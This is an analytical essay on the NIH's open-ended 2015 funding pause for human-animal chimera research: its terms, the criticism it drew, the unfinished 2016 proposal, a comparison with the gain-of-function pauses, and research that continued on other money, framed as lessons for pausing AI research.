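# The NIH's 2015 pause on funding human-animal chimera research, and what it shows about pausing AI research

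## What the NIH stopped funding in 2015, and on what terms

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's medical research agency, and American universities depend on its grants for much of their biomedical research. On 23 September 2015 it announced, in notice NOT-OD-15-158, that it would not fund experiments that put human pluripotent cells (cells that can become any tissue) into very early animal embryos. It presented this as a pause while it considered a new policy. It never issued a final policy, and its web page on *Stem Cell and Developmental Biology Policy* still lists the 2015 notice among the limits on what it funds.

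People who want a government or funder to pause AI research face several of the choices the NIH faced. The NIH case is convenient to study because its text is short and public, and eleven years of consequences have followed.

### Human cells in animal embryos

Scientists obtain human pluripotent cells either from human embryos a few days old (embryonic stem cells) or by reprogramming adult cells, often from skin (induced pluripotent stem cells). They first reprogrammed human cells this way in 2007, and the method does not destroy an embryo.

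A chimera is an organism that contains cells from two genetically distinct sources. According to the FactCheck.org article *The Facts on Human-Animal Chimeras*, a woman who has had a child may carry some of the child's cells for years, which makes her a chimera on the usual medical definition. Laboratories have also long used human-animal chimeras. Researchers routinely grow human tumor cells in mice to study cancer, the NIH noted in *Next Steps on Research Using Animal Embryos Containing Human Cells* (2016), and they put human pluripotent cells into rodents to check that the cells are pluripotent.

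The newer experiments started much earlier in the animal's life. A fertilized egg divides into a solid ball of cells and then, some days after fertilization, becomes a hollow ball, the blastocyst. After that comes gastrulation, the stage at which the embryo forms the three cell layers from which all tissues develop. The nervous system grows from one layer and the pancreas from another. A human pluripotent cell that joins a pig embryo before the layers exist could therefore end up, in principle, anywhere in the pig. Cells that researchers transplant after birth are unlikely to integrate much into the animal's existing structures, in the judgment of the bioethicist Insoo Hyun (2016), in *What's Wrong with Human/Nonhuman Chimera Research?*

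Researchers wanted to start this early because they hoped to grow human organs in livestock. By Hyun's figure, about 22 people a day were dying in the United States while waiting for a transplant. *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* (Koplin and Savulescu, 2019) describes the method. Scientists edit the genes of an animal embryo so that it cannot grow a particular organ, such as a pancreas. They then inject pluripotent cells from another species, which form the missing organ. In 2010 Kobayashi and colleagues did this with rat cells in mouse blastocysts. The mice, which would otherwise have died shortly after birth, grew working pancreases made almost entirely of rat cells.

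A mouse is too small to supply an organ for a person, so the next hosts were pigs and sheep. If the human cells came from the patient who needed the organ, the patient's immune system should in theory accept it. Chimeras also offered a way to watch human cells develop past the point scientists can reach with human embryos, which they can keep alive in the laboratory for only a short time, for technical and ethical reasons.

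### What the NIH already refused to fund

NIH policy on such experiments had changed before. The agency's August 2000 guidelines made any research that combined human pluripotent stem cells with an animal embryo ineligible for NIH funding. The Bush administration revoked those guidelines in November 2001 and replaced them with a policy about which embryonic stem cells researchers could use. An NIH spokesperson told FactCheck.org that the Bush policy did not address chimeras and so did not prohibit them.

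Under its 2009 guidelines on stem cell research (Federal Register, 2009), which were still in force in 2015, the NIH would not fund two kinds of chimera work. One was putting human pluripotent cells into the blastocysts of non-human primates. The other was breeding animals in which such cells might have contributed to eggs or sperm.

Both exclusions followed advice that the US National Academies gave in 2005. Their committee feared that mixing humans with such close relatives would blur the line between them and "threaten to undermine human dignity". The breeding rule was meant to stop two chimeras, one making human sperm and the other human eggs, from mating and conceiving a human fetus. MIT Technology Review's *NIH plans to lift funding ban on human animal hybrids* (2016) called this risk very remote but potentially disastrous for public confidence in science.

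Neither exclusion covered pigs, sheep or rodents, so from July 2009 until the pause in September 2015, a scientist could apply to the NIH for money to put human stem cells into a pig blastocyst.

### Refusing money and making a crime

The 2009 guidelines apply to the spending of NIH funds, and none of these rules made an experiment illegal. A grantee who breaks the conditions of an award can lose the money, and in a serious case the government can exclude the person or institution from all federal funding. Someone who never takes NIH money faces no penalty under these rules and can continue with a grant from a state agency or private donor, as some researchers did.

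Congress could have restricted chimera research through criminal law rather than funding. In March 2005 Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas introduced the Human Chimera Prohibition Act of 2005, under which anyone who knowingly created a "human chimera" would have faced up to ten years in prison. Anyone who profited would have owed a civil fine of at least $1 million. The bill had no cosponsors and went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to a legislative summary from the time. Brownback introduced a second version in July with a narrower definition and the same penalties, but neither bill passed.

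Brownback's bill and the NIH pause covered different things. Most of the bill's definition concerned human embryos with animal material in them, or the crossing of human and animal eggs and sperm. A pig embryo with some human cells in it counted as a "human chimera" only if the scientists had engineered the animal so that it developed human eggs or sperm, or a brain made wholly or mostly of human tissue. The bill defined that part of the crime by the animal that resulted, whereas the NIH defined its pause by a laboratory procedure, regardless of the result. An official can tell from a grant application whether the procedure will take place, but not what sort of brain a pig will have. However, defining the pause by procedure meant that the NIH also stopped experiments that carried none of the risk it had in mind.

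Members of Congress have kept trying to outlaw certain chimeras. In May 2021 an amendment to criminalize them failed in the Senate by 48 votes to 49, with 60 needed, according to BillSponsor's record of *Senate Amendment 1771 to Senate Amendment 1502* (2021). In March 2025 a group of House members introduced a Human-Animal Chimera Prohibition Act (2025), which went to committee. For now, the only federal restriction on putting human cells into a pig embryo is on NIH funding.

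### The notice, clause by clause

The notice covered experiments that introduced human pluripotent cells into the embryo of a non-human vertebrate (anything from a fish to an ape) before the embryo reached gastrulation. Projects that met all of these conditions became ineligible for new NIH funding on the day of the notice.

The NIH made no exception for small numbers of cells or for embryos that would never enter a womb. The pause applied equally to a scientist who planned to watch a mouse embryo in a dish for two days and one who planned to raise a pig to adulthood. The agency also did not exempt cells that scientists had altered so that they could not form nerve tissue, a precaution that, according to Hyun, researchers were developing at the time.

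The NIH treated projects differently depending on how far they had got in the funding process. Grant applications go through two rounds of review, first by a panel of scientists and then by the advisory council of the institute that would fund the project.

| Position on 23 September 2015 | What the NIH said it would do |
|---|---|
| Project with an existing NIH award | Deal with it case by case; refuse any supplement or revision that would add the paused work |
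| Application past both rounds of review | Hold the funding decision until the new policy; then let highly ranked applicants modify their plans to fit it |
| Application past the first round only | Keep it back from the advisory council |
| Application not yet reviewed, or not yet submitted | Leave it unreviewed until the new policy |
| Contract proposal | Award no contract; allow negotiations to go on for proposals that had already done well in review |

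The notice didn't specify what would happen to existing awards, but Carrie Wolinetz, the NIH's associate director for science policy, said in August 2016 that the pause had not affected the funding of any ongoing project, according to a STAT article republished by Scientific American as *Human–Animal Chimera Research May Resume with NIH Support*. The pause instead affected researchers who were about to start. They could leave an application in the queue or withdraw it and resubmit at the next due date, presumably with the chimera work removed.

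The NIH said the policy would stay in place "until NIH issues a subsequent policy notification". It set no end date, no deadline for reviewing the policy, and no scientific or ethical test for lifting it. The pause would therefore continue unless the NIH acted to end it.

The NIH does not seem to have expected a long wait. Its notice explained how applicants could send in extra material once the new policy came out, provided that it arrived 30 days before the first review meeting. This makes sense for a delay of one or two funding rounds, but the notice contains nothing to help a scientist whose application has waited for years. The NIH's current grants policy, under *Human Stem Cell Research*, repeats the restriction in one line and leaves out the condition for ending it.

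### Four projects under the rule

Suppose four research teams had asked the NIH for money in October 2015.

One team wants to inject human stem cells into a pig blastocyst that cannot grow a pancreas. The cells are pluripotent and the embryo has not reached gastrulation, so the NIH will not even review the application. The agency seems to have aimed the pause mainly at this kind of research.

Another team wants to put human tumor cells into an adult mouse to test a cancer drug. The pause does not affect this project because the mouse is not an embryo.

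A third team plans to transplant human brain cells into newborn mice. The pause does not cover this project either, because a newborn mouse is long past gastrulation. Researchers had already put human glial cells, which support and surround nerve cells, into the brains of newborn mice, and published the results in 2013. Koplin and Savulescu recount that the mice learned and remembered better than ordinary mice. *Are rats with human brain cells still just rats?* (Hamzelou, 2022) describes a later experiment, in which scientists implanted clumps of human brain cells in young rats and the cells formed working connections with the rats' own. The glial experiment gave more support to the worry that human cells will change how an animal thinks than anything scientists had done with a pig embryo, yet the NIH did not pause funding for that kind of work. Hyun, writing in 2016, found the omission puzzling.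 Hyun's best explanation was that cells added to an embryo may spread much further through the animal than cells added after birth.

The last team wants to put human stem cells into a monkey blastocyst. The NIH had refused to fund this since 2009, so the pause changed nothing in practice, and the refusal would continue after the pause ended. But the 2009 exclusion named only blastocysts, so it didn't cover monkey embryos at the slightly earlier solid-ball stage. The 2015 notice covered those too, and in 2016 the NIH proposed to exclude them permanently.

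### The NIH's reasons

Wolinetz gave the agency's reasons on the day of the notice, in a blog post titled *Staying Ahead of the Curve on Chimeras*. She wrote that science policy tends to react to breakthroughs after they happen, and that the NIH had an opportunity to "take a deep breath" and decide whether it needed more rules while the field was still young. She mentioned no accident or particular experiment. But the NIH issued the notice because it had just learned that scientists had already begun such work with other funders' money, according to the MIT Technology Review report excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Human tissue being grown in pigs despite government funding ban* (2016).

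The NIH was more specific in its February 2017 *Frequently Asked Questions on Chimera Proposal*. It explained that human cells meant for one organ might reach others, which could be a problem for ethics and animal welfare, especially if it led to "significant alterations of the animal's cognitive state". David Resnik, an NIH ethicist, had raised the same fear at the agency's November 2015 workshop. According to BioEdge, he said people would be very troubled by the thought of an intelligent mouse in a laboratory screaming to get out.

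The fear that chimeras might produce human eggs or sperm, which press coverage often also mentioned, explains little about the pause, because the NIH already refused to fund breeding such animals. Accidental mating was still possible, but researchers can easily prevent it by sterilizing the animals, making chimeras of only one sex, or keeping males and females apart.

### The scientists' reply

On 6 November 2015, the day of the workshop, *Science* published a letter by eleven researchers, most of them at Stanford. *Lift NIH restrictions on chimera research* (Sharma, Sebastiano, Scott et al., 2015) argued that the pause threatened progress in several fields and that the data did not support the fears behind it. Scientists had put human neurons into mouse brains in hundreds of studies, the researchers wrote, and nothing suggested that the mice had begun to think more like people. On breeding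 and on primates, they pointed to limits that the National Academies had already recommended. They also complained that the NIH was casting "a shadow of negativity" over all chimera research, including work that used no human cells. One of them, Hiromitsu Nakauchi, was trying to grow organs in pigs and sheep with money from California's stem cell agency, which the letter disclosed. He therefore had a stake in the outcome, but he also knew the experiments better than almost anyone.

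The letter is convincing on breeding, but its argument about the brain is weaker than it sounds. It relies on hundreds of studies of neurons in mouse brains, whereas the NIH had paused experiments in which human cells join an embryo at the start and could contribute to the brain as it forms, possibly in an animal much larger than a mouse. Very few people had tried this, and the letter conceded that "much work remains" on how early development differs between humans and other animals. The mice with human glial cells also weaken the letter's case. A mouse that learns faster does not think like a person, but its cognitive state has changed, and the NIH was worried about changes of that kind.

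The NIH's fear is also open to question. Hyun argued that human cells would probably not spread far in livestock. In the experiments with mice and rats, a large share of the cells outside the target organ, about 20%, came from the donor species, but mice and rats are much more closely related than pigs and people. A 2017 experiment supports Hyun so far. A team at the Salk Institute examined pig fetuses that had developed for 28 days after an injection of human cells, and found human cells in several tissues, as the NIH had feared, but only at a low rate.

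Hyun also doubted that human cells could give an animal a human kind of self-awareness, which takes years of care and company to develop even in a human child. Hyun thought the animal was more likely to end up sick and suffering. Koplin and Savulescu were more concerned, and thought it "not implausible" that some chimeras would gain abilities that matter morally, especially as the technique improved. A National Academies committee that reviewed research on human brain tissue in animals and in the laboratory called the relevant capacities "rudimentary at present" but warned that the field was moving quickly (*The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras*, 2021).

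The NIH's fear was therefore reasonable for pigs carried to term, but it had little basis for embryos destroyed after a few days or weeks. Scientists could have ended each early experiment well before birth and looked at where the human cells had gone, as Hyun recommended. The NIH could have made that a condition of its grants, and its fear was a better reason for such a condition than for pausing funding for all of this research.

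Wolinetz's argument about timing is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on thinking mice being likely. An agency may reasonably want a few months to think before it pays for something new. But both the strength of that argument and the harm the scientists complained of depend on how long the thinking takes. Wolinetz granted that uncertainty about the length of the pause had made researchers anxious. A delay of one or two funding rounds would have done them fairly little harm, but they could not tell from the notice whether the pause would be that short.

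## How the NIH reviewed the pause and why it has not ended

In the 2015 notice, the NIH promised to examine the state of the science, the ethical issues and animal welfare. Six weeks later, on 6 November 2015, it held a workshop with invited experts and broadcast it online. In August 2016 it published a proposal that would have ended the pause after little more than a year.

### From the workshop to a proposal

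According to the NIH, the experts discussed technical advances, planned research, ethics and animal welfare. The Hastings Center's *Public Comment*, an essay by five critics of the proposal, says much of the discussion focused on whether medicine needs chimeras to understand human disease and relieve the shortage of organs. The essay gives the critics' views, not those of the Center, a bioethics institute.

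In its request for public comment, the NIH concluded from the workshop that chimeras were hard to make but that there was "clear interest and potential" in making them. The Christian Legal Society (2016), an association of Christian lawyers, objected that the NIH had known both things when it imposed the pause. The society also pointed out that the NIH now described the workshop as a review of science and animal welfare, leaving out the ethical issues it had promised to examine. People did raise ethical issues at the workshop, including David Resnik in his remark about the intelligent mouse, but the NIH published no ethical conclusions with its proposal.

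The NIH announced the proposal on 4 August 2016. It would replace the pause with an extra step of review, in which an internal steering committee would advise on two kinds of project:

- Projects that put human pluripotent cells into vertebrate embryos, up to the end of gastrulation. This was the paused research, with a slightly later cut-off.
- Projects that put human cells of any type into mammals after gastrulation, if the cells could make up a substantial part of the animal's brain or substantially change how it works. Rodents were exempt. The pause had never covered this research.

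The committee would see an application only after scientific reviewers had given it a score good enough for funding. The applicant would then answer a short set of questions. The committee would consider what tissues the human cells could form, the species and age of the animal, and any evidence about likely effects on its cognition, behavior or appearance. It would also consider how the scientists planned to monitor the animal, and whether they would assess one experiment before starting the next. The committee would advise the director of the NIH institute concerned but could not veto a project. The director would weigh its advice alongside the scientific reviews and decide.

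The NIH listed these factors but set no thresholds, so an applicant could not tell from the proposal what share of human cells in a pig's brain, or what change in its behavior, would count against a project.

The agency also proposed widening its two permanent prohibitions. The ban on putting human pluripotent cells into primate blastocysts would extend to earlier primate embryos. The breeding ban would cover animals in which any human cells, not only pluripotent ones, might contribute to eggs or sperm.

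Some sample projects show how the proposal would have worked:

| Project | Under the pause | Under the 2016 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Human stem cells in a pig blastocyst | No funding | Committee advises; NIH may fund |
| Human stem cells in a mouse blastocyst | No funding | Committee advises; NIH may fund |
| Human stem cells in a monkey embryo before the blastocyst stage | No funding | Permanently prohibited |
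| Human cells in an adult pig's brain | NIH may fund | Committee advises if the effect on the brain could be substantial |
| Human cells in an adult mouse's brain | NIH may fund | NIH may fund; no committee |

So the proposal was looser than the pause on research with embryos and stricter on research affecting the brains of larger animals. It partly addressed Hyun's complaint that the NIH had left out experiments that raised similar ethical questions. But the exemption for rodents is hard to reconcile with the NIH's fear about cognition, since the experiment in which mice learned faster with human glial cells would not have needed committee review. The NIH presumably wanted to keep much routine mouse research out of the new process.

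### The dispute over lifting the pause

The NIH received more than 21,000 public comments by the deadline of 6 September. A week before the deadline, Hyun published the case for lifting the pause, arguing that scientists could handle the risks with the animal-welfare rules they already used for genetically modified animals. In 2007 a committee of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's professional body, had set out how to apply those rules to chimeras, in standards that Hyun helped write. Under those standards, researchers should record what is normal for the species, keep checking for departures from it, begin with small pilot studies and report to an oversight committee.

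Hyun also questioned the idea that human cells would raise an animal's moral status. If research on pigs is otherwise acceptable, it is unclear which new mental trait would make research on a pig with human cells wrong, and the only candidate Hyun could find was a human kind of self-consciousness. Hyun thought it was a form of "anthropocentric arrogance" to assume that human nerve cells would improve an animal's mind rather than damage it.

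The Hastings Center essay raises a problem for this plan. Scientists usually judge an animal's welfare by comparing it with a normal member of its species, and nobody knows what is normal for a chimera. An ordinary pig is still a good enough comparison for detecting pain or illness, the harms Hyun thought most likely, but it is less useful if the chimera's mind has changed in a way that gives it new needs.

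The essay also describes a dilemma. Researchers want chimeras because ordinary animals are often poor models of human disease. The more human the animal becomes, the better it serves as a model, and the stronger the objection to experimenting on it without consent. This is a serious problem for research on brain disease, because the human tissue that makes the animal useful might also alter the animal's mind. The dilemma matters much less for a pig with a human pancreas, because the pancreas is just as useful if the pig's brain is unchanged.

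Both the essay and the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, argued that there were alternatives to chimeras. The institute opposed the proposal in a joint comment with the Family Research Council, summarized in *CLI Comment on NIH Proposal to Fund Human-Animal Chimeras*. The essay suggested that changes in law and public education might relieve the organ shortage. But a country can make those changes and fund research on growing organs at the same time, so this is a weak reason to refuse all funding. The essay is more persuasive where it argues that some experiments harm animals too severely to be justified by any benefit. The NIH's proposal had no such rule for chimeras outside the two prohibitions.

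The Christian Legal Society made a legal objection as well as an ethical one. Since 1996 Congress has barred the NIH, through the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. The amendment defines a human embryo to include any organism derived from "human diploid cells", meaning ordinary human cells with two sets of chromosomes. The society argued that an animal embryo with human stem cells in it fits that definition. However, a pig embryo comes from a pig egg and pig sperm, and exists before anyone adds a human cell. The NIH evidently does not share the society's reading, since it says it funds research on animals containing human cells, subject to certain prohibitions.

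The society's complaint about the committee was stronger. The members might work for the institutes that wanted to fund the research, and the NIH had given them no ethical standard to apply. The proposal also did not limit how many human cells an animal could contain or prohibit the birth of chimeras. The society asked for outside members with training in ethics. The NIH replied in its February 2017 FAQ that the committee would consist only of government employees, with expertise in science and animal welfare. This left the agency with no visible way to judge the ethical questions it had given as its reason for pausing.

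The society appealed to the special worth of human beings, while the Hastings essay objected to ranking species in that way, but both asked the NIH to deliberate further before it decided. The pause would continue for as long as the NIH deliberated, so opponents of chimera research could keep the funding paused without persuading the agency that they were right.

### The stem cell society's guidelines

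The ISSCR meanwhile kept revising its professional guidelines, which have no legal force. The society's members have an interest in being allowed to do the research. In 2016 it recommended specialized review for certain types of chimera research, and the NIH cited this recommendation in support of its steering committee.

Slides from November 2020 on the National Academies website show that the society planned to sort the research into finer categories for 2021. Review would not be mandatory for chimeric embryos that stayed in the laboratory, but scientists should keep them alive only as long as the experiment required. Researchers working with livestock or primates should monitor the animals frequently whenever unexpected outcomes were possible. When research needs specialized review, the 2021 guidelines require the reviewers to be independent of the researchers, according to The Conversation's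 *New global guidelines for stem cell research aim to drive discussions*.

The exemption for embryos kept in the laboratory is more permissive than anything the NIH has offered. The pause still bars funding for research on these embryos, and the 2016 proposal would have sent that research to the committee.

Koplin (2022), in *Response to the ISSCR guidelines on human–animal chimera research*, argued that the ISSCR's recommendations failed to address the core ethical concerns. The Christian Legal Society made a similar criticism of the NIH, although Koplin had earlier argued for rethinking the legal limits on chimeras.

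### What happened after the comments closed

In 2016, the NIH proposed lifting its moratorium but said in its announcement that the moratorium would remain in effect while it waited for comments. Grens correctly reported this as a proposal in *NIH Reveals Plan to Fund Human-Animal Chimeras*, but some news reports that year said that the NIH had already lifted the ban.

In February 2017, five months after the comment period closed, the NIH wrote that it was still considering the comments and developing a final policy. It said it would announce the result in the Federal Register and keep the moratorium in place until then.

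In May 2021 seven senators and 25 members of the House wrote to the NIH asking for details of any ethical analysis it was pursuing. The agency had not replied by 2 June, according to The Washington Times (2021), but a spokesperson referred the newspaper to the moratorium. By then the NIH had helped pay for the National Academies report on human brain tissue in animals, published that April. The report covered ethics, but only for brain research, and its committee avoided making recommendations.

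The pause is still in force. In August 2026 the NIH policy page listed no decision after the 2016 request for comments. The agency's grants policy still contained the restriction in September, and there is no sign of a change since.

The NIH does not seem to have publicly explained why it never issued a final policy, so any explanation is conjecture. The change of administration may have been a reason, since the comment period closed two months before the 2016 election and left the final policy to new political leaders. Their budget office would also have had to approve the revised application instructions. This might explain a delay in 2017, but not why the Biden administration didn't finish the policy in its four years.

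The number of objections may also have deterred the agency. The NIH received more than twice as many comments, about 49,000, on its draft stem cell guidelines in 2009 and still issued the final version that July, but President Obama had ordered it to produce guidelines within 120 days. It had no such order in 2016.

The most likely explanation is that nobody with power over the NIH pressed it to decide. Lifting the pause would probably have brought angry letters from Congress and headlines about human-pig hybrids, while leaving it in place hurt a fairly small group of scientists, some of whom had other funders. The agency can act on contentious research when its leaders want to. In January 2026 it stopped funding research that uses human fetal tissue from elective abortions. It also paused the approval of new embryonic stem cell lines while it studies alternatives to them, and its policy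 page lists no end date for that review.

### Two pauses on gain-of-function research

The US government has twice paused funding for gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. As the NIH did with chimeras, the government tied each pause to a new policy, and it produced the policy both times.

The first pause began in October 2014 and covered new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The government asked a standing board of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to recommend a policy. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such projects one at a time.

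This pause depended on what an experiment was likely to do to a virus, so officials had to make predictions about individual projects. In 2016, an NIH committee did this for a proposal to run coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It let the work go ahead although members had concerns, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that obtained the records. The chimera pause avoids disputes over such predictions because the NIH defined it by procedure.

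President Trump began the second pause on 5 May 2025 with Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was complete. Two days later, the NIH stopped accepting applications for such work and said in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that the policy would come within 120 days. It then gave institutions until 30 June to search their existing projects for such research (Elliott, 2025).

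The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. It bars federal agencies from ever funding research that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function. Agencies can fund research that might meet the definition if an independent review body concludes that it does not.

According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension continues after the policy's release until agencies have issued guidance on carrying it out and the review body exists. The government set deadlines of 18 October for the review body and 17 November for guidance to research institutions. The NIH's guidance was apparently still missing on 24 November, when Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still described the flagged research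 as paused and told institutions to keep watching for guidance. At least one of the two conditions therefore seems unmet. The policy also gives agencies 180 days to issue their own detailed guidance, so the suspension could easily last into 2027.

The 2025 order also reached further than the chimera pause. The NIH did not require anyone to report privately funded chimera research. According to a summary by the law firm Lathrop GPM, *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, the order called for a strategy to govern, limit and track research that receives no federal money. In the 2026 policy, the government conceded that it would need new legislation to stop all such research. In the meantime, it attaches conditions to the grants it already gives. A university that takes federal money for life sciences must look for dangerous or potentially dangerous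 gain-of-function work that others fund on its premises, and report it every year. If it breaks the rules, it can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, although refusing may count against it if it ever applies for federal funding.

| Pause | What would end it | Reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
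| Chimeras, from 2015 | A new NIH policy, with no deadline | NIH money | No final policy; still in force |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–2017 | A new federal policy | Federal money for certain work on three kinds of virus | Ended with project-by-project review |
| Gain-of-function, from 2025 | A new policy, due in 120 days; then guidance and a review body, also with deadlines | Federal money, plus reports on other work at funded institutions | Most dangerous work prohibited; flagged projects apparently still suspended in late November 2026 |

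The government issued the gain-of-function policy more than ten months after its 2025 deadline, but the deadline let anyone see how late it was. The NIH never set a date for the chimera policy, so no one can show that it is late or by how much. The White House also ordered both gain-of-function pauses and could demand results from the agencies, whereas the NIH imposed the chimera pause on itself and answered to no one for finishing the review.

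## What the pause stopped and what went on without NIH money

Whether the chimera pause worked depends on what the NIH wanted from it. If the agency only wanted to avoid paying for these experiments, the pause seems to have worked. If it wanted time to write a policy, it has had eleven years and has not finished one. But most people who want to pause a kind of research want less of it to happen, whoever pays. To tell whether a pause achieved that, we need to know which projects the funder turned away, which of them went ahead on other money, and how the field would have developed without a pause.

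### The applications the NIH held up

The pause spared existing projects, so its direct effect was on new proposals. *NIH to lift moratorium on human–animal chimera research*, a 2016 news item from the British charity Progress Educational Trust, cited *Science* in saying that the NIH had not yet received any applications for the organ-growing research. This seems to be a misreading of Jocelyn Kaiser's *Science* report, reposted by the website Madan as *NIH moves to lift moratorium on animal-human chimera research*, which says only that the NIH "wasn't yet funding such research".

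Wolinetz said in November 2015 that a growing number of requests to fund chimera research had prompted the pause, according to GBH's radio report *Should Human Stem Cells Be Used to Make Partly Human Chimeras?* (2015). In the same report, Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, who led the Salk Institute's chimera research, said he had thought he was about to get an NIH grant for it. So the pause probably held up at least one strong application.

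The NIH does not appear to have said how many applications it set aside or how much money the applicants requested. Even a full count would leave out scientists who read the notice and decided not to apply. Others may have waited for the pause to end. Kaiser reported that in August 2016 Wolinetz hoped to lift it by late January 2017. A scientist who believed this had little reason to spend those months looking for another funder.

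### Pregnancies on American farms

Some teams did this research without NIH money. *Human-Animal Chimeras Are Gestating on U.S. Research Farms* (Regalado, January 2016) estimated that US researchers had started about 20 pregnancies with pig-human or sheep-human chimeras in the preceding 12 months, based on interviews with two teams in California and one in Minnesota. The teams had not yet published the work, and they had not let any of the animals be born.

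This estimate is weaker evidence against the pause than it looks. More than eight of the 12 months it covers came before the pause, and Regalado did not say how many pregnancies started afterwards. The count is also rough. In August 2016 MIT Technology Review, which had published the January estimate, described it as "several dozen sows and sheep". An embryo injected with human cells also doesn't necessarily become a chimera. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at MIT, told the magazine that as far as he knew, no human cells had survived to become part of the animals.

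California's stem cell agency paid for some of these experiments and the US Army paid for others, according to BioEdge. So one federal agency was funding a kind of research that another had declined to fund. But the California money, at least, did not replace NIH grants, because the NIH imposed the pause after learning that scientists already had it. Pablo Ross of the University of California, Davis, is a better example of substitution. BioEdge reported that he turned to other funders after the NIH's decision and continued putting human cells into pig embryos, which his team removed from the sow after 28 days.

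### The human-pig embryos of 2017

Ross was also a senior member of the team, led by the Salk Institute, that ran the best-known experiment of the period. In *Interspecies Chimerism with Mammalian Pluripotent Stem Cells*, Wu, Platero-Luengo and colleagues (2017) tagged human stem cells with fluorescent proteins so that they could find them later, and injected three to ten into each pig blastocyst. They transferred 1,466 of these embryos to 41 sows, which produced 18 pregnancies, and collected 186 embryos after three to four weeks.

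Only 67 of the 186 embryos showed a fluorescent signal, and 50 of those were underdeveloped, compared with 37 of the 119 without a signal. The human cells may therefore have been interfering with the pigs' growth. Most of the 17 normal-sized embryos with a signal contained very few human cells. One of the four types of stem cell did better than the rest and had started to form several kinds of tissue. *Human-Pig Hybrid Created in the Lab* (Blakemore, 2017) reports Jun Wu's estimate that about one cell in 100,000 was human. By comparison, when the team put rat cells into mouse embryos, rat cells made up about 10% of the heart of one mouse that lived for two years.

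Blakemore wrote that the Salk team had relied on private donors, but the paper lists a wider group of funders: two American charitable foundations; the University of California, through a grant to Ross; a Catholic university and a medical foundation in Spain; a research foundation in Murcia; and Spain's economy ministry.

The researchers did the pig work at UC Davis and in Murcia. The Spanish partnership seems to be older than the pause, since one of the Spanish ethics approvals carries a 2014 number and the project took about four years in all. So the NIH doesn't seem to have pushed that part of the work abroad.

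Research done without NIH money could still have oversight. UC Davis's stem cell oversight committee approved the experiments there. The team also stopped by day 28, partly so that an embryo with many human cells could not develop a mature central nervous system.

### Experiments since then

Researchers have continued to put human cells into animal embryos in the United States and elsewhere. At the University of Minnesota, Mary and Daniel Garry and their colleagues put human stem cells into early pig embryos, where the cells formed the inner lining of blood vessels, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Humanized mice’* (2020). That lining helps trigger rejection of a transplanted organ, so a pig organ with vessels lined with human cells might be easier to transplant.

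In April 2021 Izpisua Belmonte's group and a team at Kunming University of Science and Technology in China published experiments in which they injected human cells into macaque embryos. They kept the embryos in dishes and ended every experiment within 19 days of the injection. Salk Institute's *Chimeric tool advanced for wide range of regenerative medicine, biomedical research applications* (2021) explains that the researchers used monkeys because human cells had done poorly in pigs and they wanted to see how the cells behaved in a closer relative of humans. It adds that they worked with the Kunming team because it had developed a way to keep monkey embryos alive outside the body for longer. The institute's announcement does not name the funders.

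The 2015 pause probably had little to do with this research being done in China, though critics of funding pauses might cite it as research that moved there because of one. The NIH had refused since 2009 to fund research that put human stem cells into primate blastocysts.

The most advanced organ result also came from China. In June 2025, researchers at the Guangzhou Institutes of Biomedicine and Health reported pig embryos with beating hearts that contained human cells, according to Rock-Torcivia (2025), in *For the first time, scientists grow beating human-pig hearts for 21 days*. The embryos survived for 21 days, so the team was still far from growing a transplantable organ.

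### Calculating the net effect

When a funder withdraws from a field, the field's total funding falls by the share that funder supplied, multiplied by the fraction of that money that nobody replaces. In a hypothetical case where a funder supplies 60% of a field's money and other funders replace half of it, total funding falls by 30%.

The calculation is harder for a new field. The NIH was not yet funding the work on growing organs in pigs and sheep, so the pause could not have cut current spending on it. The relevant share is the one the funder would have supplied later. The invented numbers below, in millions of dollars a year, show how this can mislead an observer.

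| Source of money | Before the pause | Later, if there had been no pause | Later, with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pausing funder | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Total | 10 | 25 | 17.5 |

The pause again reduces spending by 30%, from 25 to 17.5. But observed spending still rises from 10 to 17.5, which could make the pause look as if it did nothing. For the same reason, a list of experiments that went ahead after 2015 cannot show that the NIH pause failed.

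It is not known how much NIH money the pause kept from chimera research, or how much private money replaced it. The NIH has not put a value on the applications it held, and nobody can know which of them it would have funded. Private donors do not have to publish what they give, and papers such as Wu et al. usually name their funders but not the amounts. It is also hard to tell whether a foundation gave money because the NIH had paused its funding or would have given it anyway.

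### Did the pause move the research or slow it down?

The pause may have mostly moved chimera research to other funders and other countries. Ross's change of funders supports this, and the Minnesota work shows that American universities could continue. But much of the evidence for a move abroad is weak. The Spanish partnership seems to have begun before the pause, and the monkey experiment fell under an older rule. Chinese institutes might well have done their own work whatever the NIH decided. *Human embryonic stem cells contribute to embryonic and extraembryonic lineages* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017), for example, describes putting human cells into mouse embryos at a state laboratory in Beijing, which had no obvious need for an NIH grant.

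The other reading is that the pause slowed academic research and signaled a limit that scientists elsewhere respected. There is some evidence that it slowed research. Izpisua Belmonte did not get the grant he expected, and research on large animals, which Nakauchi called "very slow and expensive" in Stanford Medicine's *Growing human organs*, is hard to fund in other ways. In 2021, *Running the full human developmental clock in interspecies chimeras* listed the NIH pause among the rules that "prohibit meaningful progress" in the United States. It was written by researchers in the field, who wanted the work to go ahead and so had a reason to stress the obstacles, but who were also in a position to know about them.

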